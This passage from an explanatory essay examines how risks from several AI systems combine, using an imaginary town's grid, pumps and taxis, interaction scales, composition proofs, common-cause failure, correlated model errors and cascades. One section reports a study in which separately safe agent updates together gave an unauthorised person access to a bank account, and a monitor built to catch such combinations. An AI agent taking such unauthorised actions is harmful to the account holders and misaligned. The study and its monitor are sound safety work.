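For someone deciding where to act, the additive scale is usually more useful because it counts people. VanderWeele and Knol use another set of asbestos data, in which these shares of each group developed lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.56 points | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 3.55 points | 4.7 |

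Keeping asbestos away from 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 among 1,000 non-smokers. But the ratio of cancer risk with asbestos to risk without it is higher for non-smokers, so an official who relied on ratios would protect them first and prevent fewer cancers.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, which researchers seldom do. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported an additive measure. This is probably because standard statistical software produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

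RERI reliably shows whether a combination is more than additive, but its value depends on the background risk. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, men have a 2% risk with neither exposure, 3% with either one and 6% with both. For women the figures are 1%, 2% and 5%. The interaction adds 2 percentage points for each sex, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women.

### Applying the test to AI

To apply this test to two AI systems, a regulator would need four rates: for towns with neither system, with only the first, with only the second and with both. Suppose the yearly chance of a day without water is 1% with neither AI controller, 2% with only the grid controller, 2% with only the pumping controller and 4% with both. Each controller doubles the risk whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. On the additive scale, the combination raises the risk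 by one percentage point (4 − 2 − 2 + 1) more than the two separate increases combined, or one extra day without water per century in each town.

Real rates would be hard to collect because they would have to come from many similar towns over many years. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends RERI to three or more factors, but the number of groups to compare doubles with each added system, so three systems require eight rates and ten require 1,024.

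Ratios also fail for dangers that didn't exist before AI. A town without driverless taxis has no chance of losing them, so calculating a relative risk would mean dividing by zero. The difference in risk can still be calculated. The background risk in the original town example was zero, which is why adding the three expected losses was enough.

The choice of scale can also mislead people who build danger scores. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying ratings for capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and persistence (how long a system keeps operating), because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. A program that runs once and stops would score zero for persistence, and therefore zero overall, even though its one action could do lasting damage.

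As an illustration, they instead add up the factors, include interaction terms for pairs of factors, and pass the total, *u*, through the S-shaped curve *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose two factors each add 2 to the total, with no interaction term. If the total starts at −6, the score is 0.002 with neither factor, 0.018 with one and 0.119 with both, which is more than three times the additive prediction. If the total starts at 0, the scores are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The additive prediction is then 1.26, but the score cannot exceed 1, so the combined effect is less than additive.

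Only the factors' position on the curve has changed. For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even a positive interaction term does not guarantee a more-than-additive score. They have not fitted their formula to data, so it is not evidence of how real AI dangers combine.

### Eighteen risks at 10% each

The survey by Saeri and colleagues put 18 AI risks at a 10% or higher probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030. It is natural to ask how likely at least one of those catastrophes is. Treat each risk as exactly 10%. If all 18 catastrophes happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is

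1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

Adding the probabilities gives 180%, which cannot be a probability. It corresponds to an expected 1.8 catastrophes, because expected counts add just as expected losses do. This average is the same whether the risks coincide or are independent. If they coincide, it comes from a 10% chance of 18 catastrophes at once. If they are independent, the chance of all 18 is one in a billion billion.

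Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from their figures that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they did not assess that joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated. To illustrate the effect of correlation, suppose governments and companies are equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each risk has a 2% probability if they handle it well and 18% if they handle it badly. Each risk still has a 10% probability overall. If the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%.

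Overlaps between the survey's categories would lower the figure further. But it could exceed 85% if some catastrophes made others less likely, for example if extreme centralisation of power ended the race between AI developers. The experts' 18 separate probabilities are compatible with all of these possibilities.

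## Systems that are safe apart and unsafe together

Each of the town's three systems can cause a loss by itself, so the calculations so far have covered how much worse the losses become in combination. Two systems together can also cause a harm that neither could cause alone. An inspector who tested each system separately and perfectly would put its risk of that harm at zero, so any risk from the combination would be more than additive.

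### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two systems can reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof treats a system as a set of *capabilities*, or things it can do, such as searching for flights or cutting the power to a building. Rules describe how capabilities lead to further ones, and each rule applies only when all its conditions are met.

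Mathematicians call the set of all capabilities a system can reach its *closure*, written cl(*A*) for a system that starts with the set *A*. To compute it, we start with *A*, add the results of every rule whose conditions are met, and repeat until nothing new appears. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*.

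- One system has only *u*₁. The rule cannot fire without *u*₂, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, and the system is safe.
- The other has only *u*₂. For the same reason, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, and it is safe too.
- Together they have both conditions, so the rule fires. Now cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

If every rule had a single condition, two safe systems could not become unsafe together. We could trace any outcome they reached together back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. The system that had that capability could have reached the outcome alone.

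In the town, let *u*₁ be the grid controller's ability to switch off the pumping station during a power shortage. Let *u*₂ be the pumping controller's ability to let the water tanks run low until electricity is cheaper. The forbidden outcome is that the town runs out of water. The town still has water if the station is switched off while the tanks are full, or if the tanks are low while the pumps can refill them. But if the station is switched off while the tanks are low, the town can run out.

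The theorem contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. Suppose the grid controller switches off the station on five days a year and the tanks are low on 10% of days. If the two are unrelated, the town can expect one dry day every two years. But electricity is most expensive when it is scarce, so the pumping controller will tend to delay pumping on the same days that the grid controller cuts power. If the tanks are low on 80% of those days, the town can expect four dry days a year.

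### Limits of the theorem

Spera concludes that any design relying only on checks of individual components is structurally incomplete, however carefully engineers build the components. That is true if each check covers only what a component can do alone. A stricter check could forbid any system from switching off the pumping station, and then no combination could complete the rule, but the town would lose a useful way to handle shortages.

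The idea is also older than AI agents. Spera acknowledges that security specialists have studied for decades how people can combine separately harmless permissions.

In the model, capabilities only add to one another, so removing a part from a safe system always leaves a safe system. But removing a real safeguard can make a safe system unsafe, as when a grid controller loses its protective relay. Because capabilities only add, the model also cannot directly represent a connection that prevents harm, such as an outage warning that gives the pumps time to fill the tanks.

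Another of the paper's theorems, that extra capabilities bring diminishing gains, is wrong. Spera relies on it to guarantee the quality of a quick method for choosing which capabilities to add. In the three-capability example, adding *u*₁ to an empty system gains one capability, and so does adding *u*₂, but adding both gains three. The central proof does not depend on this theorem.

Once someone has listed all the rules, a computer can quickly find the closure of any combination. Listing the rules is harder, because an engineer who designs software for a power grid might never think to write one about the water level in the tanks.

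### Joint conditions in ordinary tasks

Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that require several software tools, from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed two or more capabilities to be present together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

These figures measure how tasks are structured, not how often they cause harm. The tasks were ordinary, and joint conditions are a normal part of useful work. In Spera's example, a travel agent can offer a discounted package once it has booked a flight, a hotel and insurance. The figures do not show how many joint conditions lead to something forbidden, and Spera does not present them as evidence of any real safety incident.

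The count is also provisional. A program identified the joint conditions in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the records by hand. Their agreement was good, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But one team processed both benchmarks, and it had no results from its planned repetition on two others when the paper came out.

Spera works for Minerva CQ, a California company, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Both facts are reasons for caution about claims that the methods are practical, but they matter less for the proof, which readers can check.

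### Telephone features that interfere

Telephone companies had the same difficulty once computerised switches made it easy to add features. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a *feature interaction* as a way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining the system's overall behaviour.

Zave gives examples in which every feature works as its designers intended, but the combination defeats one of them. In one, Carol blocks calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Forwarding replaces the caller's number with Bob's, so when Alice calls Bob, the call gets through to Carol. In another, Bob writes to Alice through an email service that hides his address, then sets an automatic holiday reply. If Alice writes back, the automatic reply goes to her from his real address and reveals who he is.

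Such interactions were common. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight telephone features and found that 20 of the 28 possible pairs interacted, in 37 different ways. Many of the interactions were only a nuisance. For example, two features that used the same button signal could not work at the same time.

Zave insists that some interactions are good. For example, a doctor phoning a patient from home can display a work number, and if the patient calls back later, another feature uses that number to find the doctor. The telephone evidence is therefore much stronger support for the premise that connections change behaviour than for the premise that they make it worse.

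### Secure computers that leak when connected

In the 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied whether secure computers stay secure when connected, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a report by Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, gives an example of two secure computers that become insecure when connected.

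The example uses a security property under which someone who sees only public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A sends and receives some number of secret messages, then announces "stop" and publicly reports whether the total was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A may also have sent any number of secret messages. System B works the same way, except that it waits to receive "stop" from outside.

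Now an engineer connects the two systems so that each one's secret outputs become inputs to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. If three secret messages pass between them, both systems count three and report "odd". If an outsider also sends one secret message to A, A counts four and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". Anyone who sees the two reports disagree can infer that a secret message came from outside.

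Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two systems with a stronger property, called *restrictiveness*, always produces a system that also has it. Among other things, restrictiveness requires that a secret input arriving just before a public one must not change the public response. System B fails this test because one more secret message before "stop" turns "odd" into "even".

Safety can also depend on how the systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that a related security property survives when the connections contain no feedback. The town's grid and pumps do form a feedback loop, because prices affect when the pumps run and the pumps' demand affects prices. Spera's title is too sweeping if read as a claim about every kind of safety, since some properties survive any connection and others survive only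 certain layouts.

### Leveson and the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls safety "a system property, not a component property". She distinguishes it from reliability, the probability that something does what its specification requires. For example, a chemical plant can make its product reliably while releasing poison into the neighbourhood.

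One of Leveson's cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The ship was not on its usual route, and the loading ramp could not reach its upper deck, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let water run to one side. The accident report speculated that if the ship had been moving more slowly and in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

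A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open, so open doors alone were not enough to sink a ferry. This resembles a rule with several conditions. Leveson argues that the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the schedule each made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but did not know how those decisions would combine. The case differs from Spera's example, however, because one of the conditions was an ordinary failure. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin.

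Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that in many, if not most, software-related accidents, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and the requirements were wrong. They give no count, so this is a judgment from long experience. Component tests are still useful, since some failures, such as a burst pump casing, are dangerous in any system.

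### Agent updates that fail together

An agent in a group can fail for reasons unrelated to the other agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems of several AI agents, warns against assuming that interaction between agents causes every failure in these systems.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, a study of agents that update themselves. A *harness* is the software around a language model, including its memory, instructions and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group authorised to use any stored bank account, and another stores the details of an account. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the money, just as *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*.

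Zhang and colleagues ran each agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. Epidemiologists compare the same four conditions when they study two exposures. The researchers kept a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and if, with each update alone, it stayed safe and could still do its task. They also tested sets of three updates, keeping only those in which every smaller combination met the same standard.

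| Benchmark | Pairs kept | Unsafe only together | Sets of three kept | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm, and checking every pair would have missed the 18 failures that involved three updates. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than Spera's count that separately safe parts can fail when combined.

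Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how often this happens in agents that companies use. The 22 AgentDojo failures came from 60 versions of one banking task and a pool of only 11 updates, so they are not independent. The agents also ran on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model well behind the best models of late 2026.

Zhang and colleagues then built a monitor that checks any action combining updates that might interact. It reduced the 43 pairwise failures to three while checking between a fifth and a third of the actions. But the monitor used the benchmarks' safety criteria, and an operator outside a benchmark would first have to write such criteria.

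Components can also contradict each other without doing anything dangerous. Suppose one part of an agent puts the chance of a power cut at 5%, and another puts the chance of losing both power and water at 8%. Either figure could be right, but not both, because losing both services includes losing power. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, found similar contradictions in 33% to 94% of the groups of estimates tested, depending on the setting. A mathematical correction fixed them, but asking another language model to combine the estimates did not.

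### Contracts between systems

Engineers can address all these examples by writing down what each part needs from the others. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, objected that properties such as McCullough's can demand too much of each component. They proposed taking the actual connections into account by stating the conditions each component relies on and those it guarantees.

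This approach is now known as *contract-based design*. A contract consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is guaranteed to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service provides valid authorisation information. If the components' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions, engineers can work out what the whole system will do without testing every combination.

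In the town, the grid controller could guarantee that no power cut to the pumping station lasts more than four hours, assuming that the station's demand stays below an agreed limit. The pumping controller could guarantee to stay below that limit and to refill the tanks to a six-hour supply within three hours of the power returning, assuming that no cut lasts more than four hours. The reasoning is circular, but it works if each controller keeps its guarantee for as long as the other has kept its own, because then neither can be the first to break one.

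Even so, the town could run out of water. If two four-hour cuts came an hour apart, the tanks might not refill between them, even though both controllers had met the contract. The contract must also require at least three hours between cuts. Leveson and Thomas's warning about flawed requirements applies here, because proving that software meets its contract cannot show whether the contract is missing a requirement.

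*Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches probabilities to the guarantees. The chance that at least one guarantee fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, however strongly the failures are correlated. So if three guarantees each have a 99% chance of holding in the running system, the chance that all three hold is at least 97%. With 20 such guarantees it is at least 80%, and with 100 this reasoning gives no assurance.

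They sketch a design for a care robot told to visit three rooms and bring water. Its software has three layers, each relying on what the previous one guarantees. The first checks the plan against the instructions and the home's policies. The second checks whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and limits the force of its arm.

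### When a contract is realistic for agents

Contracts are most practical when an agent acts through a narrow channel that other software can check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* applies them to an agent's calls to outside tools, so a program can check a refund against its limit without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Contracts also suit the grid and pumping controllers, because they exchange prices and electricity, which engineers can measure. The town could enforce the most important condition with a float switch that blocks any power cut while the tanks are low. As long as the switch worked, the condition would hold even if neither controller were trustworthy.

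Probabilities are harder to establish. The same instructions can lead an agent to different plans, and each step depends on earlier ones. Even if test runs were independent, engineers would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a guarantee holds at least 99% of the time, and about 30,000 to show 99.99%. Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers must re-estimate the probabilities whenever someone replaces the underlying model. An agent that rewrites its own memory and tools, like those Zhang and colleagues tested, could make the results out of date between one task and the next.

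An ordinary contract also provides no guarantee once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This requires measuring how large the violation is, which is easy for a robot's speed, but there is no accepted way to do it for the meaning of a plan written in English.

The least realistic case is a group of agents that instruct one another in ordinary language. Bensalem and colleagues' design covers only one agent, and its first layer checks that a person authorised the request, not whether messages from other agents are true. False messages can mislead an agent without containing an openly malicious instruction, and the resulting errors can spread. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that would trace each instruction to a verified person, but leave its design as an open problem. Tracing an instruction would not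 show whether the facts attached to it were correct.

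## Shared models and common-cause failure

A contract between two systems covers only what they exchange. Systems that exchange nothing can still fail together if they depend on the same thing, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. In the imaginary town, the grid controller, the pumps and the taxis use the same forecasting model, so one fault could reach all three in several ways:

- **The model:** each system runs its own copy, and every copy misjudges demand on the same cold evening.
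- **An update:** the supplier sends out a faulty new version, and all three systems install it overnight.
- **The supplier:** the company goes out of business, and nobody maintains the model any more.
- **The training data:** even if the town bought three models from three companies, all of them might have learned from weather records that contain no severe winter.

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, apply the same reasoning to essential services in a 2026 review, also titled *SoK*. They warn that compromised data, cloud services or update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

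### Telling a shared cause from a cascade

In a *cascade*, one system's failure causes the next. We can tell a cascade from a common-cause failure by asking whether the second system would still have failed if engineers had repaired the first in time. Suppose the grid controller blacks out the pumping station and the pumps stop. The pumps would have kept running if engineers had restored the power, so this is a cascade. Now suppose a bad forecast leads the grid controller to buy too little electricity and the pumping controller to leave the tanks half empty. Repairing the grid controller would not fill the tanks, so the failures have a common cause.

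Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common cause. In the cascades he describes, components share a load, so each failure puts more strain on the rest. Common causes and cascades also need different remedies. A backup generator at the pumping station would stop the cascade in the town, but it would do nothing about the bad forecast.

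Whether a failure is common-cause or a cascade can depend on what counts as a system. If all three controllers get their forecasts from one online service, its failure can disable all of them. An analyst could call that a cascade starting at the service. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, recommend treating such cases in nuclear plants as explicit dependencies. In the town, the assessor would list the service as a fourth system with its own failure rate. Separate copies of a model with the same defect are harder to handle because no single box on the diagram represents the defect.

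### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have a simple model for failures of that kind. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures, *β*, comes from shared causes, and that a shared cause always disables every unit at once. If each unit fails with probability *Q*, the model splits that probability into two parts:

*Q* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *βQ*.

The first part is independent and the second is shared. The chance that all *n* units fail is then approximately

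*βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]ⁿ.

With the town's 1% yearly chance of failure and a *β* of 10%, the shared part is 0.1% and the independent part is 0.9%:

| Number of systems | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if *β* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Sharing makes the failure of all three systems about 1,000 times as likely. The table also shows why identical backups are a poor defence. The chance that they all fail cannot drop below *βQ*, or one in 1,000, however many the town installs.

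If losing all three systems costs $1 billion instead of $30 million, the extra $970 million adds about $970,000 a year to the expected loss, more than three times the $300,000 expected from the three systems measured separately. Without that extra cost, the expected loss would stay at $300,000.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and it is high for hardware. Ma and colleagues put the shared fraction at about 1.07% for failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants. With a *β* of 1%, the town's extra expected loss would be only about $98,000 a year. It would match the original $300,000 at a *β* of about 3%.

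Pumps may be a poor guide to software, however. Two pumps wear out at different rates, but two copies of a program will usually make the same mistake given the same input. For identical copies doing the same job, *β* could be close to 100%. The town's systems do different jobs, so their *β* is the share of serious failures that come from the forecasting model and affect all three. Nobody has measured that share for AI systems in real towns.

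The model also ignores shared causes that disable only some of the units. Suppose half of the shared causes that hit one system also hit both of the others, and the rest hit only one other. Then the chance of losing all three systems falls to about one in 2,000, and the extra expected loss roughly halves. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, notes that plants' own risk assessments have generally replaced the beta-factor model with one that accounts for these partial failures. It still describes the simpler model as useful when data are scarce, as they are for the town.

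Even the better models can miss shared causes that affect different kinds of equipment. The NRC usually groups only redundant components within the same system, largely because it collects data that way. Yet in 1998 the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The pumps had different drives but similar packing. Similarly, a power grid and a taxi fleet are different systems but may use the same forecasting model.

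### Programs written separately

Buying different software should help if different programmers make different mistakes. This is the idea behind *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

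Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed together on two tests.

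Some of the mistakes involved geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. No program contained another's code, so common-cause failure does not require a shared component.

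They cautioned that their result came from one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They took it to mean that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an article on a software blog, compares the results, again using a million tests:

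| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they did so about 70 times as often as independent failures would predict, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The ratio was higher partly because the individual AI-written programs appeared to fail less often, which sharply lowers the number of joint failures expected by chance. For a town, the absolute number of joint failures matters more than the ratio. Changing the programming language hardly affected that number, so using different languages would add little useful variety.

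### Language models that make the same mistake

Using different language models does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
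|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. In one surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models. A buyer who chose these two models for variety would have got very little of it.

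Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would fool people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so different questions may explain part of the gap.

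Such a high correlation leaves little to gain from asking several models. If *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance (the average squared deviation) and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging the forecasts multiplies that variance by

[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

Averaging three independent forecasts reduces the variance by two thirds. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by 53%, and at 0.77 it falls by only about 15%.

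Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct answer loses the vote when more models choose the same wrong one.

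These tests show that a regulator should not assume that two operators' models will fail independently just because they came from different companies. None of the tests measured failures in power grids or water systems.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same model by many decision-makers. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field is planted with the same variety. Kim and colleagues studied how monoculture affects hiring by having language models rate real résumés for simulated firms. Each firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

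If 20 firms each interviewed 25% of applicants, chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% would get none.

Some of this agreement may be justified, since 20 perfect recruiters would also reject the same unqualified people. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has few other places to apply.

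Monoculture could benefit the average applicant even if it shuts others out everywhere. Kim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work arguing that firms would still hire about as many people, and that applicants with several offers would have more choice of where to work.

### When sharing is safer

A shared component can be more reliable than several separate ones. Three towns that pool their money can afford more testing than any one of them could alone, and an engineer who finds a defect can repair every copy with one update. Common-cause failures can also become less frequent. In Ma and colleagues' data on nuclear plants, they fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, although these counts do not show what caused the decline.

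Suppose the town can choose between one well-maintained forecasting model and three separate models with less support:

| | One shared model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that each system fails | 0.3% | 1% |
| Shared fraction of failures, *β* | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly chance that all three fail | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Expected loss per year | $381,000 | $495,000 |

The shared model has the lower expected loss, even though its *β* is five times as high, because each system fails less often. But it also makes the billion-dollar disaster 50% more likely, so a town that could not survive that loss might reasonably choose the separate models.

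Repairing every copy at once is also risky, because a faulty update can break them all, as has happened in real outages. The town could reduce this danger by updating the taxis first and waiting a few days before updating the grid and the pumps. It would keep most of the benefits of a shared model, although urgent security repairs could not always wait.

### When variety is worth its cost

On average, variety pays for itself when

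fall in the chance of joint failure × extra loss from joint failure > yearly cost of variety + any rise in ordinary losses.

Suppose using separate suppliers would reduce the town's *β* from 10% to 2% without making any system less reliable. The chance of losing all three systems would fall by about 0.08 percentage points. Because a joint failure adds $970 million in losses, this reduction would save the town about $776,000 a year on average. If the new models made most of the same mistakes and *β* fell only to 8%, the saving would be just $194,000. If a joint failure cost no more than three separate ones, using different suppliers would save nothing on average, though the town might still pay to do so to make a catastrophe less likely.

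The hardest part is finding out how far *β* would fall. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. To check that the town's systems fail together only once in a million years, engineers would have to observe many similar towns for a combined total of millions of years.

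Knight and Leveson recommended against relying on chance to produce variety. Hardware designers look for specific ways parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, and software engineers may need similar methods. For the town, a second language model trained on much the same data would be a weak backup. A simple rule based on the highest demand ever recorded would be less accurate on most days but less likely to fail for the same reason as the first model.

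Variety is also more useful where disagreement can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. The town's taxis could pull over if two forecasts disagreed. Cutting the power would be a poor response for the grid, so its controller would need a cautious plan for running without a trusted forecast. Neither arrangement would help if both forecasts were wrong in the same way.

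## Cascades: when one failure causes the next

Even if the town bought three unrelated forecasting models, a blackout could still stop its water pumps. The size of such a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure tends to cause, and a small change in that number can make the cascade much larger or smaller.

### The branching model

The simplest model of a cascade also describes the early spread of an infection. Suppose each failure directly causes *R* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *R* more, those cause *R*², and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

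*S* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

Everything after the 1 is *R* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *RS*. If *R* is below 1, this gives

*S* = 1 / (1 − *R*).

| *R* | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. Once *R* reaches 1, the series has no finite sum, and above 1 a cascade can spread through the whole network.

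Cascading risk is therefore more than additive whenever *R* is above zero. But "the risks multiply" is a poor description, because the multiplier is 2 in one network and 100 in another, and there is no multiplier past the threshold.

Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. Suppose a failure causes two more 45% of the time and none otherwise, so that *R* is 0.9. More than half of cascades end with the first failure, but a few very large ones bring the average up to ten. If the chance of causing two more rises to 60%, *R* is 1.2, yet two thirds of cascades still die out on their own. An operator could therefore see many small failures end harmlessly in a network capable of total collapse.

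### A cascade in the town

Suppose a grid failure stops the pumps half the time and the taxis, which need charging, half the time. The pumps and taxis don't affect the grid or each other, and each system still has its own 1% yearly chance of failure.

A grid failure now causes one further failure on average. Pump and taxi failures cause no others, so the cascade stops after one step, with an expected total of two failures, even though the grid's average matches the dangerous value *R* = 1. An assessor therefore has to know which systems fail next as well as how many.

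| | No links | Grid failures spread |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the pumps fail | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Expected yearly loss, at $10 million per failure | $300,000 | About $400,000 |
| Yearly chance that all three fail | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 400 |
| Extra expected loss if a triple failure costs $1 billion | About $1,000 | About $2.5 million |

The ordinary losses rise by a third, while the chance of all three systems failing rises about 2,500-fold. These figures assume that a blackout stops the pumps and the taxis independently. If long blackouts stop both and short ones stop neither, the chance of all three failing doubles to 1 in 200.

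Now suppose that when any of the three systems fails, it stops each of the others half the time. *R* is 1 again, and the series has no finite sum. The true expected total is only 2.25, because the town has three systems and none of them can fail twice in the same cascade. The branching model suits large networks, where a spreading failure seldom reaches a part that has already failed.

### Complexity and tight coupling

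The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential account of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies combine two properties that make an eventual major accident inevitable, however well people run them.

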